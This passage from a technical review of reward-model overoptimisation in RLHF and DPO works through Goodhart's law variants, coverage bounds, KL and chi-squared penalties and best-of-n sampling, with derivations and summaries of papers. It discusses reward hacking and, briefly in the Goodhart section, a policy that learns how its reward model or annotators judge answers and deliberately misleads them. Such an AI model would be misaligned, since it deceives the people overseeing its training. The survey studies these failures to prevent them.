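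The set-up may also understate overoptimisation. The proxy and gold models were both based on GPT-3, so they may have shared errors, which would not show up as a gap between their scores. In the 2023 conference version of the paper, Gao and colleagues describe the measured overoptimisation as a lower bound and warn that the underestimate probably grows as the proxy approaches the gold model in size.

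Lambert describes a 2022 experiment that stayed closer to human judgement. Bai and colleagues split a preference dataset in half, trained one reward model on each half and optimised a policy against one of them. After about 150,000 training samples, improvements on that model no longer carried over to the other. Because both halves came from the same dataset, this method would miss any bias the annotators shared.

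### The same pattern in direct alignment

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) studied overoptimisation in DPO and related methods in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They trained language models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using 92,000 human comparisons. They tested DPO and two variants with different loss functions, IPO and SLiC, at seven strengths of the KL constraint. GPT-4 judged how often the model's summary was better than the one in the dataset.

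Win rates rose with KL divergence and then fell under all three methods. With weak constraints, the 6.9-billion-parameter models mostly did best after a quarter of one pass through the data and then got worse. The smallest model overoptimised almost immediately. IPO, which targets a fixed gap between the preferred and rejected answers, was the least affected, and at 6.9 billion parameters it showed little or no decline.

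The reinforcement-learning formula fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. But a quadratic in d, which is essentially the best-of-n formula, fitted them about as well as the reinforcement-learning formula. The data therefore support a single peak but can't show which formula is right. GPT-4's judgement, like the gold model's, is also only a substitute for human judgement.

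The same study gives less reason to trust tests on fixed data. Under DPO and SLiC, the implicit reward's accuracy had little or no relation to the win rate. Under IPO, the two were weakly related, but the relation disappeared among models of the same size. This does not directly contradict the finding about test loss, because in these methods the policy and the reward are one model and change together.

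Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues explain the decline with a version of the span argument in which each possible answer is a separate direction. In their simplest case there are three answers, and the data contain one preference for the first over the second and one for the second over the first. The loss only requires the policy to give those two answers equal probability. A policy that chooses each half the time satisfies it, and so does one that almost always chooses the third answer, which does not appear in the preference data.

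### Four forms of Goodhart's law

These curves show how true reward declines, but not why. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways optimising a proxy can go wrong.

In the regressional form, the proxy equals the goal plus noise, so selecting for high proxy values also selects for noise. If a reward model's scores contain random errors, the highest-scoring of 1,000 answers is probably good, but its score is probably too high.

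In the extremal form, optimisation moves into a region where the relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant describe two versions. In the first, the learned relationship was always a simplification that worked well enough on ordinary cases. For example, a reward model trained on short answers might learn that longer is better, which is roughly true up to a few hundred words and false beyond that. In the second, the relationship changes at some point, as it might once an answer is too long for anyone to read. *Embedded Agency* (2019) likens the difference between regressional and extremal failures to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation.

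The causal form occurs when a policy changes something that correlates with the goal but does not cause it. Informative answers tend to be long, so length correlates with quality. A policy that pads its answers raises the score without making them more informative.

The adversarial form involves another agent with its own goals. One of Manheim and Garrabrant's examples is the cobra effect, named after a supposed episode in colonial India when people bred cobras to collect a reward for dead ones. The RLHF counterpart would be a policy that works out how its reward model or annotators judge answers and deliberately misleads them.

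Manheim and Garrabrant note that the forms often occur together and that an adversary can work by causing any of the other forms. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, a response to an earlier version of the scheme, objects that the adversarial category is too broad to be very useful. It also questions whether Goodhart's law was originally about the regressional form. The regressional form is still the best place to start in explaining the measured curves, because it makes a precise prediction.

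### Noise predicts a shortfall but no decline

Let X be the gold reward of an answer and Z an independent error, so that the proxy reward is X + Z. If both are normal, the expected gold reward of an answer with proxy reward p is

E[X | p] = E[X] + (p − E[X] − E[Z]) · Var(X)/(Var(X) + Var(Z))

The fraction at the end is the slope of an ordinary linear regression of X on X + Z. If gold reward and error both have mean 0 and variance 1, the fraction is one half. An answer with a proxy reward of 4 then has an expected gold reward of 2. Combining this with the expected maximum of n normal draws gives the results for best-of-n:

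| n | KL (nats) | Proxy reward of the winner | Expected gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 2.18 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 3.55 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 4.58 | 2.29 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 6.04 | 3.02 |

The proxy overstates the gain by a factor of two throughout, and the shortfall grows from 1.09 to 3.02, but gold reward never falls. More noise would lower the fraction of the proxy gain that is real without making it negative, so on average a higher proxy reward always means a higher gold reward. If noise were the only problem, developers could optimise as hard as they liked without reducing gold reward on average. Halving the scores would correct the overstatement but would not change which answer scores highest.

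The formula also holds approximately when the error is small and bounded instead of normal. It can fail when errors have heavy tails, meaning that extreme errors are much more common than under a normal distribution. *Catastrophic Goodhart* shows that some policies can then earn unlimited proxy reward while being no better than the reference policy. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that optimisation with such errors can even become harmful.

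### Why Gao and colleagues blame the extremal form

Since gold reward did fall, Gao and colleagues concluded that either the errors broke the formula's assumptions or another form of Goodhart's law was involved. They thought the extremal form was mainly responsible. The reward model had learned from answers the policy gave before optimisation, and its scores became less reliable as optimisation moved the policy away from those answers.

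The proxy score and the initial gain in gold score both grow roughly in proportion to d, and Gao et al. interpreted the gap between the two slopes as the regressional effect. They attributed β mostly to the extremal effect, because the β term eventually turns the gain into a loss. On this interpretation, the fall in β with reward-model size means that larger reward models stay reliable further from their training data.

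Gao and colleagues expected the causal form of Goodhart's law to look much like noise in their data, with a shortfall in gold reward but no decline. Best-of-n gives another reason to doubt that the causal form explains the decline. In Manheim and Garrabrant's scheme, the causal form requires an intervention, and best-of-n only selects among answers the reference policy has already written. If that policy's longer answers tend to be more informative, selecting for length still selects for information to some extent. Yet gold reward also fell under best-of-n. Gao and colleagues ruled out the adversarial form because their models were not capable enough for deliberate strategies. That judgement applied to the models of 2022, and they warned that their curves might break down for systems that can manipulate a reward model.

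This argument by elimination is incomplete because Gao and colleagues never measured the distribution of the proxy's errors, so heavy tails remain a possible explanation. The conference version discusses only the regressional form of Goodhart's law. When a reader online doubted that the effects could be separated so cleanly, Gao and colleagues replied that some of the regressional part could be, but agreed that the rest was "a bit blurry". The extremal explanation is still the most plausible, especially since the robots in Tien and colleagues' experiments visibly moved into states that the training data hardly covered.

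### Which forms a missing direction can produce

The worked example contains two of the four forms, which can be separated exactly. The proxy is a + 0.5c, where a is accuracy and c is stated confidence. If people did not care about confidence, the true reward would be a, and 0.5c would be independent noise with variance 0.25. The regressional formula then gives a gain in true reward of 1/1.25, or 0.8, times the gain in the proxy. At t = 4 the proxy has risen by 5, so the predicted gain in true reward is 4, which equals the gain in accuracy.

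But the true reward in the example is a − c², and average confidence has moved 2 standard deviations from its best value, which lowers the true reward by another 4 points and cancels the gain. The loss is extremal because the false weight does little harm near c = 0, where the true reward hardly changes with confidence, but the harm grows with the square of the distance from there. In the best-of-n formula, the false weight of 0.5 lowers α relative to the slope of the proxy (1.26 against 1.58) and produces all of β.

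A wrong weight alone is not enough to make true reward rise and then fall. Suppose people mildly dislike confidence at every level, so that the true reward is a − 0.5c. The proxy then has the wrong sign on c, but true reward changes by t − 0.25t, or 0.75t, so it keeps rising. If the true reward were a − 3c, the change would be −0.5t, and true reward would fall from the start. When the features are normal and the true reward is linear, the tilt changes true reward at a constant rate, so a peak requires a penalty that gets steeper as the policy moves further out.

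Manheim and Garrabrant's description of a learned simplification fits this case fairly well. They attribute such simplifications to too few observations or a preference for a simpler measure. Here, the pairs with equal confidence provide no observations about c, and a reward linear in a and c cannot express c². But they also assume that the proxy's relationship to the goal held at least approximately in the data, and the weight on c came from the initialisation and never reflected any relationship.

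The causal form of Goodhart's law can arise when a direction is missing because two features, such as accuracy and confidence, always vary together. Reinforcement learning can then raise confidence without raising accuracy, much as the robot arm in Tien and colleagues' experiment learned to spin.

A missing direction cannot produce the adversarial form of Goodhart's law by itself, since that form requires an agent with different goals. Such an agent could exploit the missing direction if it were capable enough to work out which differences the annotators had never judged. Ordinary optimisation does not require this knowledge, because it increases a score that includes 0.5c whether or not anything in the system represents the error.

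The steady gains from adding data beyond 2,000 comparisons could come from a smaller regressional shortfall or a smaller extremal loss, and the experiment was not designed to tell them apart. Gao and colleagues' comparisons all came from answers written before optimisation. Adding more of them averages out random error, which reduces the regressional shortfall. It also gives better estimates of features that vary a little within pairs, which could reduce the extremal loss.

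## The view that better coverage by the data is the remedy

One view treats overoptimisation as an estimation error. On this view, the reward model has the wrong weights in some directions because the labels there are few or uninformative, so more labels in those directions should correct them. The case is strongest when the true reward is linear in features the reward model already has, r*(x, y) = w*·φ(x, y), and annotators follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, because the only possible error is then a poor estimate of w*. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, worked out how large that error can be and how much true reward the resulting policy can lose.

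### Deriving the coverage coefficient

Let d again be the difference in features between the two responses in a pair. Averaging the matrix d·dᵀ over all n pairs gives Σ, the covariance matrix of the feature differences. If Δ = ŵ − w* is the error in the fitted weights, then

ΔᵀΣΔ = average of (Δ·d)² over the pairs

The square root of this, written ‖Δ‖_Σ, is the typical error in the predicted reward difference on pairs from the dataset. If the compared responses hardly differ in some direction, that direction adds almost nothing to this error, however wrong its weight is.

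The bound on this error starts from the curvature of the logistic loss. Moving the weights away from w* by Δ adds a curvature term of at least about γ‖Δ‖²_Σ to the average loss, where γ = 1/(2 + e^m + e^(−m)) and m is the largest reward gap between two responses in a pair. γ falls from 0.25 at m = 0 to 0.007 at m = 5, because annotators almost always choose the better response when the gap is large, so their choice provides little information.

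The labels are random, so the gradient of the loss at w* is not exactly zero. It averages n independent errors, and with p features its size, measured with the inverse of Σ, is about √(p/n). The fitted weights have a loss no higher than that of w*, so the curvature term can't exceed the gradient's contribution, which is at most √(p/n)·‖Δ‖_Σ. Dividing by ‖Δ‖_Σ gives, with high probability and for some constant C,

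‖Δ‖_Σ ≤ (C/γ)·√(p/n)

Now let s be the difference in average features between a new policy and the reference policy. The learned reward predicts a gain of ŵ·s, which is wrong by Δ·s. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

|Δ·s| ≤ ‖Δ‖_Σ · √(sᵀΣ⁻¹s)

The second factor is the coverage coefficient. If the feature differences are uncorrelated and the policy moves along a single feature, the coefficient is the size of that move divided by the typical difference in that feature within a pair.

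Suppose annotators make n = 10,000 comparisons, and the policy raises a feature's average by 2. Annotators' choices are most informative when the two responses being compared have equal rewards, so the standard error of the predicted gain is at least 2/√n, or 0.02, times the coverage coefficient.

| | Well-covered feature | Thinly covered feature |
|---|---|---|
| Typical difference within a pair | 1.41 | 0.02 |
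| Coverage coefficient for a move of 2 | 1.4 | 100 |
| Smallest possible standard error of the gain | 0.03 | 2 |

The first column describes responses drawn at random, with feature values that follow a standard normal distribution. To match that precision for the thinly covered feature, developers would need 5,000 times as many comparisons of the same kind, or 50 million. Alternatively, they could collect 10,000 new pairs that differ in the feature by 1.41.

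If the pairs never differ in a feature, Σ has no inverse. Zhu and colleagues handle this by adding a small number λ to its diagonal, which also adds a term to the error bound. These two effects of λ offset each other, so the bound on the error in the predicted gain never falls below a constant times the size of the move times the largest weight the model allows. More data of the same kind can't lower that minimum, which agrees with the span argument.

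They also measure s from a reference point, because comparisons determine only differences in reward. For instance, suppose a prompt has two responses, with features (1, 1) and (1, 0). The first feature is the same in both, so it can't affect which response is better. The first response looks badly covered when measured from zero, but it has a coefficient of at most 1 when measured from the second response.

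When both responses in every pair are drawn independently from the reference policy, and their features are normally distributed with the same covariance for every prompt, Σ is twice that covariance. For an exponential tilt, the coverage coefficient then equals the square root of the KL divergence. A policy 10 nats from the reference has a coefficient of 3.2, so 10,000 comparisons could in principle determine its gain to within about 0.06. This explains why a KL penalty can limit estimation error, and why it may fail to do so when the compared responses were not drawn from the reference policy.

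The 0.06 figure applies to a policy chosen in advance. An optimiser selects policies with high predicted gains, and those gains tend to be overestimated. With 4,096 features, the possible error for the worst direction at 10 nats is roughly 4 points, so many comparisons are needed even when they are well chosen. The guarantee also weakens when developers train the features along with the linear head. For such nonlinear rewards, Zhu and colleagues obtained a bound with an extra term that does not shrink as n grows, and they left open whether it can be removed.

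### A good fit and a bad policy

The fitted reward therefore converges in the ‖Δ‖_Σ sense, but ‖Δ‖_Σ averages the error over the dataset, while the optimiser concentrates on the highest-scoring responses. Zhu and colleagues constructed a four-response problem in which the policy that maximises the fitted reward loses at least 0.1 of true reward on average, for every n above 1. The pairs in this problem depend on n, so a larger dataset need not include more comparisons of the response that causes the loss.

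A pessimistic policy succeeds on the same problem, with a loss that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. It subtracts from each policy's predicted gain the largest error that the bound allows:

ŵ·s − f·√(sᵀΣ⁻¹s)

where f is the bound on ‖Δ‖_Σ. The proof is short. With high probability, this penalised score is never above a policy's true gain. The chosen policy has the highest penalised score, so its true gain is at least the penalised score of any other policy, including the one the developers would ideally want. The ideal policy's penalised score, in turn, is at most 2f·√(sᵀΣ⁻¹s) below its true gain, with s now being the ideal policy's own move. The loss is therefore at most twice f times the ideal policy's coverage coefficient.

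The data then need to cover only one good policy, whereas plain maximisation needs coverage of every policy that might wrongly be ranked first. Zhu and colleagues proved that no other method can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor across all problems with the same degree of coverage. So the strongest argument for better data already assumes some restraint on the optimiser.

The same matrix shows where new labels would help most. Zhu and colleagues suggest comparing the two responses whose difference d has the largest value of dᵀΣ⁻¹d. In the table's example, this value is 2,500 for a pair that differs by 1 in the thinly covered feature and 0.5 for a pair that differs by 1 in the other.

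### Two errors that sparse data can cause

Rashidinejad and Tian (2025), in *Sail into the Headwind*, distinguish two ways chance errors on rarely compared responses can harm a policy. In Type I reward hacking, a poor response looks good because it happened to win its few comparisons, and the policy moves towards it. In Type II, a good response looks bad because it happened to lose them, and a policy that already gave good responses gets worse.

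They proved that both types of failure can happen with only three possible responses and rewards between 0 and 1. In the Type I case, the data cover the best response well, but a poor response may appear in only one comparison. If the poor response is preferred in that comparison, DPO and several related methods produce policies whose expected reward is more than 0.15 below that of the best available policy. In the Type II case, the initial model is already the best available policy, and training lowers its expected reward by more than 0.1. Each failure has a probability of at least 1/(e(1 + e)), or about 10%, however large the dataset.

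That figure matches a simple calculation. If a response has a 1 in N chance of appearing in each of N comparisons, it appears exactly once with probability at least 1/e, or 37%. A response that is worse by one point wins a Bradley–Terry comparison with probability 1/(1 + e), or 27%. Multiplying the two gives 10%. A larger dataset doesn't make the failure less likely if the rare response becomes rarer at the same rate.

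A small KL divergence does not prevent either type, because KL measures distance from the initial model, and researchers often reuse comparisons collected from other models. A response can then be common under the initial model but almost absent from the data. DPO's penalty allows the policy to move towards such a response, because the move adds few nats to the KL divergence.

Someone who favours better data can accept all of this, since both failures depend on a single label that happened to favour the worse response. With 100 comparisons between the same two responses, the chance that the worse one wins at least half is less than one in a million. Rashidinejad and Tian instead propose an algorithm that discounts poorly covered responses and untrustworthy labels.

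### Limits set by the pool of candidates

Annotators can label only the responses they are shown. Zhang, Chaudhari and da Silva (2026), in *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback*, studied a learner with a fixed pool of recorded behaviour and a budget of B labels. The labels are numerical rewards instead of comparisons, and the rewards are linear in known features.

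Their coverage coefficient κ is the smallest number for which, in every feature direction, the best policy's mean squared feature value is at most κ times the pool's. If the best policy has a mean squared value of 4 along some feature and the pool has 0.04, κ is at least 100. The bound on the learned policy's shortfall has two parts. One depends only on the pool, so no choice of labels can reduce it. The other shrinks roughly as √(κ/B) if the learner chooses labels by how much they reduce uncertainty, so a pool with κ = 100 needs about 100 times as many labels as one with κ = 1 for the same guarantee.

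If the best policy uses a direction that is absent from the pool, κ is infinite, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that no labelling strategy can recover it from labels alone. In the worked example with accuracy and confidence, a pool has this defect if its responses to each prompt are all equally confident. Comparisons require more varied responses than numerical labels do, because a numerical label on one very confident answer provides some information about confidence, but a comparison does so only if the two answers differ in confidence.

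Even within a good pool, the ideal labels are those that reduce uncertainty about how the best policy behaves, and the learner doesn't know that policy in advance. Zhang and colleagues use the current policy as a guide, mixed with the behaviour in the pool so that an early mistake doesn't exclude useful directions. If a direction is missing from the pool, though, the learner needs new candidates, and the obvious source is the policy itself.

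### Sampling from the current policy

Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, explain why new comparisons can be more useful than old ones. They analyse DPO run in rounds. In each round, the current policy generates pairs of responses, annotators label them, and DPO fits a new policy to those labels.

Let r be the distance between the current policy's weights and the target's, and let C(r) be the worst coverage coefficient at that distance. It compares how much the features vary under the target policy with how much they vary under the sampling policy. After a round with n comparisons, the new distance satisfies

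(new r)² ≤ K·C(r)/n

where K collects the constants. A smaller distance improves coverage, which makes the next batch more informative. Kim and colleagues call this the coverage improvement principle.

For example, take C(r) = e^(2r), their crudest upper bound, with a starting distance of 3 and batches large enough that K/n = 1/200. The successive bounds on r are 1.42, 0.29, 0.09 and 0.08. If all the comparisons came from the initial policy, C would stay at e⁶, or 403, and reaching 0.08 would take about 330 batches instead of four. But with batches a fifth as large, the first round would give a bound of 3.2, which is no improvement on the starting distance of 3, so the argument fails at the first step.

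In general, learning from the initial policy alone can require a number of comparisons proportional to C/ε² for a final error of ε, where C is the coverage coefficient at the start. With sampling from the current policy, the number is instead proportional to the larger of 1/ε² and C·log(1/ε). Both methods still depend on C because a policy that almost never produces the right kind of answer has to produce many answers before annotators see one.

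Kim and colleagues also show how to avoid that drawback. They draw half of each batch from a fixed distribution designed to vary every feature direction, and two rounds are then enough. However, computing this distribution requires optimising over all possible responses to each prompt, which is infeasible for free-form text.

The theorem supports the direction of the effect much better than its size. With 4,096 features, its batch-size condition requires roughly a billion comparisons per round, before including the coverage coefficient. It also assumes that DPO can represent the target policy and that the labels are exact. If a biased AI judge provides the labels, the policy converges to the judge's preferences. Fresh labels also failed to correct the robot's behaviour in the small test by Tien and colleagues, though ten new trajectories per round may have been too few.

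### Coverage can collapse during optimisation

The on-policy argument depends on the policy's coverage improving during training. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) prove in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* that coverage can get much worse. They measure coverage by how often a policy gives an optimal response, or equivalently by the average number of draws needed to get one.

In their example, the initial model needs at most six draws. They then run REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method from which PPO descends, with exact gradients and the true reward. The average reward rises at first, but the probability of the optimal response falls until the expected number of draws is exponential in 1/√ε, where ε is the required final accuracy. The gradient is then almost zero, so recovery takes exponentially many steps.

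A short calculation suggests how this can start. In the simplest policy class, where each response has its own adjustable score, a gradient step changes that score in proportion to the response's probability times its reward minus the average reward. Suppose the best response has reward 1 and probability 1/6, the runner-up has reward 0.9 and probability 1/2, and the rest have reward 0. The average reward is 0.62, so the steps are proportional to 0.064 for the best response and 0.142 for the runner-up. The runner-up was already more probable, and this step increases its lead over the best response.

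A KL penalty towards the initial model doesn't solve the problem, because a penalty weak enough to let the policy come within ε of the best reward has little effect until coverage has already collapsed. Best-of-n avoids this because it always samples from the initial model. If each draw has a one in six chance of being optimal, the best of 16 responses misses the optimum only about 5% of the time.

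This problem differs from overoptimisation because the reward in the example is correct and keeps rising. It matters for data collection because a policy that has stopped producing the best responses can't supply them for labelling. Kim and colleagues avoid it by assuming that each round minimises the DPO loss exactly, which is a convex problem in their setting.

Huang and colleagues propose resetting the reference policy to the latest policy at regular intervals and keeping a strong penalty between resets. If each stage finds its exact optimum, the policy after k stages is proportional to π₀·exp(k·r/β), where β is the penalty's coefficient. The probability of the optimal responses never falls, and the shortfall in reward is at most β·log(C)/k, where C is the initial model's average number of draws. A similar guarantee holds for approximate optimisation if the errors are small.

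Resets preserve coverage, but with a learned reward they also amplify the reward's errors. After k resets, the policy is the same as it would be under a penalty k times weaker, so the errors have k times the influence on log-probabilities. In the worked example with the learned reward a + 0.5c and β = 1, true reward would peak after two stages and return to its starting value after four. If the reward is imperfect, resets therefore need new labels along the way.

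A different group, Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), offers another defence in *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?*. They prove that under a KL penalty, a policy whose penalised reward is close to the optimum must also cover the optimal policy. This is false without the penalty, because two policies can earn nearly equal rewards while each always gives a different single response. The penalty rules out such policies because it makes the optimal policy spread its probability over many responses.

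The strength of this guarantee depends heavily on β. With rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 1, a policy within 0.1 of the optimum has a coverage coefficient of at most 1.9. With β = 0.1, the bound for the same gap is about 500 million. The guarantee therefore doesn't rule out coverage collapse, which occurs when the penalty is weak.

### When DPO's policy class is too narrow

*Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, by Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), describes a setting in which DPO fails even though there are no problems with coverage or noise. The initial policy gives all responses equal probability, and there are unlimited comparisons that follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly. DPO fails because the policy class is too small to contain the right policy.

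Their example has three responses with rewards 1, 2 and 0. The policy has one adjustable number θ, and its probabilities are proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. It can therefore make the first response more likely than the third only by making the second, which is the best, less likely. If nearly all the comparisons are between the first and third responses, DPO raises θ to fit them. Gopalan and colleagues prove the failure for a large β, but it is easy to calculate for β = 1 as well:

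| Method | Probability of the best response | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Initial policy | 33% | 1.00 |
| DPO, nearly all comparisons between the first and third responses | 9% | 0.85 |
| DPO, equal numbers of each comparison | 48% | 1.17 |
| Reward model first, then optimisation | 66% | 1.42 |

DPO finds the reward closest to the true one among those its policy class can express, and how often each kind of comparison appears in the data determines which reward counts as closest. More comparisons in the same proportions would therefore give the same bad policy. Balancing the comparisons helps considerably in this example, which supports choosing data carefully, but the resulting policy is still worse than the best one in its class.

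The most direct answer to the objection, shown in the last row, is to train a separate reward model that can learn all three rewards. Optimisation then finds the best policy in the class, which under a KL penalty can't have a lower average reward than the initial policy. AuxDPO, a fix within DPO from Gopalan and colleagues, adds extra variables to the implicit reward so that the fitted reward can leave the narrow class, but mainly in directions that would not change the best policy.

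A separate reward model avoids the problem only if its own features can express the true reward. In the worked example, the true reward is a − c², which a model that is linear in accuracy and confidence cannot express. Its weight on confidence therefore again depends on which pairs annotators compare.

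## The view that optimisation should be held back where the reward is uncertain

Annotators can compare only a tiny share of the responses a language model could write, so even a well-chosen dataset leaves parts of the reward uncertain. On this view, the optimiser should rely on the reward where the data support it and discount it elsewhere. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that missing information in the data is not the only cause of overoptimisation, and that a large part of the problem is how badly existing algorithms use the information available. They reason that a dataset with little information about the best policy may still be enough to find the best of the policies it covers well.

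The methods differ mainly in what information they use about the gaps in the reward model. They can also discourage good responses whose reward is uncertain.

### The KL penalty and heavy-tailed errors

The KL penalty uses only the probabilities of the two policies. It contains no information about what annotators compared, so it can't detect a missing direction. In the worked example with the learned reward a + 0.5c, raising average confidence by one standard deviation adds half a nat of KL divergence, the same as raising average accuracy by one. A strong penalty therefore limits the real gains as well as the damage. True reward in that example peaks at +1.00 after 2.5 nats, whereas a policy that raised only accuracy would have gained 2.24 with the same 2.5 nats. This fits the finding by Gao and colleagues that the penalty did no more than early stopping would have.

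A policy can also exploit reward errors heavily when its KL divergence from the reference policy is small. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is the true reward and X is the error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. They prove that if U is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, a policy can reach an arbitrarily high average proxy reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence. If V is light-tailed, its average can hardly change at such a small divergence, so nearly all of the gain in proxy reward is error.

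The proof takes the responses whose error exceeds some threshold h and raises their total probability from q, under the reference policy, to p. The resulting KL divergence from the reference policy is about p·log(p/q) nats. Suppose q = 1/h³. With h = 1,000 and p = 1%, the average error rises by about 15 points at a KL divergence of 0.15 nats. With h = 1,000,000 and p = 0.001%, the same rise requires only 0.0003 nats. If the error were standard normal under the reference policy, those KL divergences could raise its average by at most 0.55 and 0.02, respectively.

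The light-tailed case is more encouraging. If V and X are both light-tailed and independent, and V has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty raises the average true reward without limit. Independence matters a great deal here. Kwa and colleagues give an example where V is standard normal and the error has a standard deviation of 2 when V is between −1 and 1, and is zero otherwise. The error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of quality. But a proxy reward above 6 almost always comes from an ordinary response with a large error, because a response with V above 6 is a one-in-a-billion event. As the threshold rises, the average true reward of the selected responses approaches 1 and stays there. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but a direct calculation gives 1.)

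To find out which case applies in practice, they tested two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. Both models scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and Starling also scored 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model. The scores looked light-tailed, although Starling's result on random tokens was ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences that Starling scored highly. The best one scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33, but the chat model would almost never write it. A policy that gave this response 1% of the time would gain about 0.02 points, at a KL divergence of 13.4 nats from the chat model.

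This is reasonable evidence that these two models don't fail catastrophically, though the search covered a tiny fraction of possible sequences, and the tests measured the tails of the reward, so the tails of the error can only be inferred. Developers can also rule out heavy tails by bounding the reward, but this is a drawback if very large rewards are sometimes real, as they are for an agent that trades stocks.

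If errors are light-tailed, something else must explain the decline that Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the explanation is dependence between the error and the true reward. The worked example has such dependence, because the proxy exceeds the true reward by c² + 0.5c, an error that is light-tailed but grows as the true reward falls.

### A penalty matched to the reward model's error

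A better penalty would grow with the error the policy might be exploiting. Let ε be the reward model's typical (root-mean-square) error on responses from the reference policy, and let C be the average of π(y|x)/π₀(y|x) over the responses that π gives. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

average error under π ≤ √C · ε

KL divergence can stay small while C becomes very large. Suppose a policy raises one response's probability from one in a million to one in ten. The KL divergence is then only 1.1 nats, but C is about 10,000, so the policy's average error could be as high as 100 times ε. The error reaches this bound if the reward model is wrong by 10 points on that response and correct on all others, which makes ε 0.01 and the policy's average error 1.

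Huang, Zhan and colleagues therefore penalise the chi-squared divergence, (C − 1)/2. The optimal policy becomes

π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · max(0, (r(x, y) − λ)/β)

where λ makes the probabilities add up to one. A response's probability now grows in proportion to its reward, where the exponential tilt makes it grow exponentially. With rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, the chi-squared penalty can multiply a response's probability by at most 11, while the KL penalty allows a factor of up to 22,000.

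They give an example with four responses to one prompt. A safe response has probability 1/2 and true reward 0.5. Two rare responses have probability 1/(2n) each, where n is the number of comparisons, and one of them has reward 1 and the other 0. The fourth response has reward 0. The reward model can represent only two possibilities, which differ in which rare response is the good one. About 14% of the time, the data contain neither rare response, so the reward model may pick the wrong one. For n = 1,000, the resulting policies are easy to calculate:

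| β | KL: probability of the bad rare response | KL: average true reward | Chi-squared: probability of the bad rare response | Chi-squared: average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2% | 0.37 | 0.1% | 0.37 |
| 0.15 | 2.6% | 0.47 | 0.3% | 0.50 |
| 0.05 | 96% | 0.02 | 0.6% | 0.50 |
| 0.01 | 100% | 0.00 | 2.6% | 0.49 |

The reference policy's average reward is 0.25. A well-chosen KL penalty does nearly as well as chi-squared here, but one that is slightly too weak does very badly. Neither policy gets the full point from the good rare response, and no method could reliably identify that response from these data.

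Their algorithm, χPO, applies the idea to DPO by replacing log(π/π₀) in the loss with π/π₀ + log(π/π₀). They prove that how far it falls short of any given policy depends on how well the data cover that one policy. The pessimistic method of Zhu and colleagues has a similar guarantee, but it requires a linear reward and χPO does not. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts and had GPT-4o compare its summaries with a baseline. At a standard setting, χPO won 56.5% of comparisons and DPO won 55.8%, a difference well within the noise. After four passes through the data, the figures were 48.0% and 38.0%. With the penalty's weight, β, ten times smaller, they were 51.6% and 0.5%. The same β restrains χPO more than DPO, so these last figures mainly show that χPO tolerates a badly chosen β.

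The guarantee assumes that annotators compared responses drawn from the reference policy and that the model can represent the true reward. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) gives a similar guarantee for a method that doesn't need to know where the comparisons came from, though its proof covers only finite sets of prompts and responses. Preferences must also follow from a single reward. If people can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, Huang, Zhan and colleagues prove that covering one good policy is not enough for any algorithm.

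Like the KL penalty, the chi-squared penalty can't detect a missing direction. It depends on how often the reference policy gives a response, which is the same whether or not the responses in any pair differed in confidence. If the two responses in every pair are equally confident, the typical error in the worked example stays at 1.5 points however many labels are collected, and the penalty discourages changes in accuracy as much as changes in confidence.

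### Restraint in best-of-n

Best-of-n has only one setting, n, which determines both how many good responses the method finds and how strongly it exploits errors. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove that its shortfall against a policy with coverage C is at most about

C/n + √n · ε

ignoring constants and logarithms. The first term falls with n, because a larger sample is more likely to contain a good response. The second rises with n, because a larger sample is also more likely to contain a response whose score is badly wrong. With C = 4 and ε = 0.01, the best choice is about n = 86, for a bound of 0.14. By n = 10,000 the second term alone is 1, so if rewards lie between 0 and 1 the bound guarantees nothing. The best achievable shortfall in such problems is around √C · ε, or 0.02 with these numbers, and they prove that best-of-n sometimes can't reach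 it at any n.

Their alternative samples responses from the chi-squared policy without training. It draws n responses, uses their scores to estimate λ, and then accepts each response in turn with probability proportional to max(0, r − λ), so the highest-scoring response isn't always chosen. Drawing more responses only brings the result closer to the chi-squared policy, so the guarantee doesn't deteriorate as n grows. The number of draws needed is roughly proportional to 1/β, whereas sampling from the exponential tilt in the same way could take exponentially many.

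They compared the two methods on mathematics and science questions, using four reward models and n = 8,192. On school mathematics problems with the weakest reward model, best-of-n reduced the accuracy of the small language model Phi-3-Mini by 5.6% relative to its ordinary answers, while the cautious method raised it by 0.9%. With the largest reward model, best-of-n raised accuracy slightly more than the cautious method did, by 13.1% against 12.4%. The cautious method had the higher average in eight of the 12 combinations of task and reward model, often by less than the margin of error. The comparison somewhat favours the cautious method, because they tuned β but kept n at 8,192 for best-of-n.

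### Disagreement between reward models

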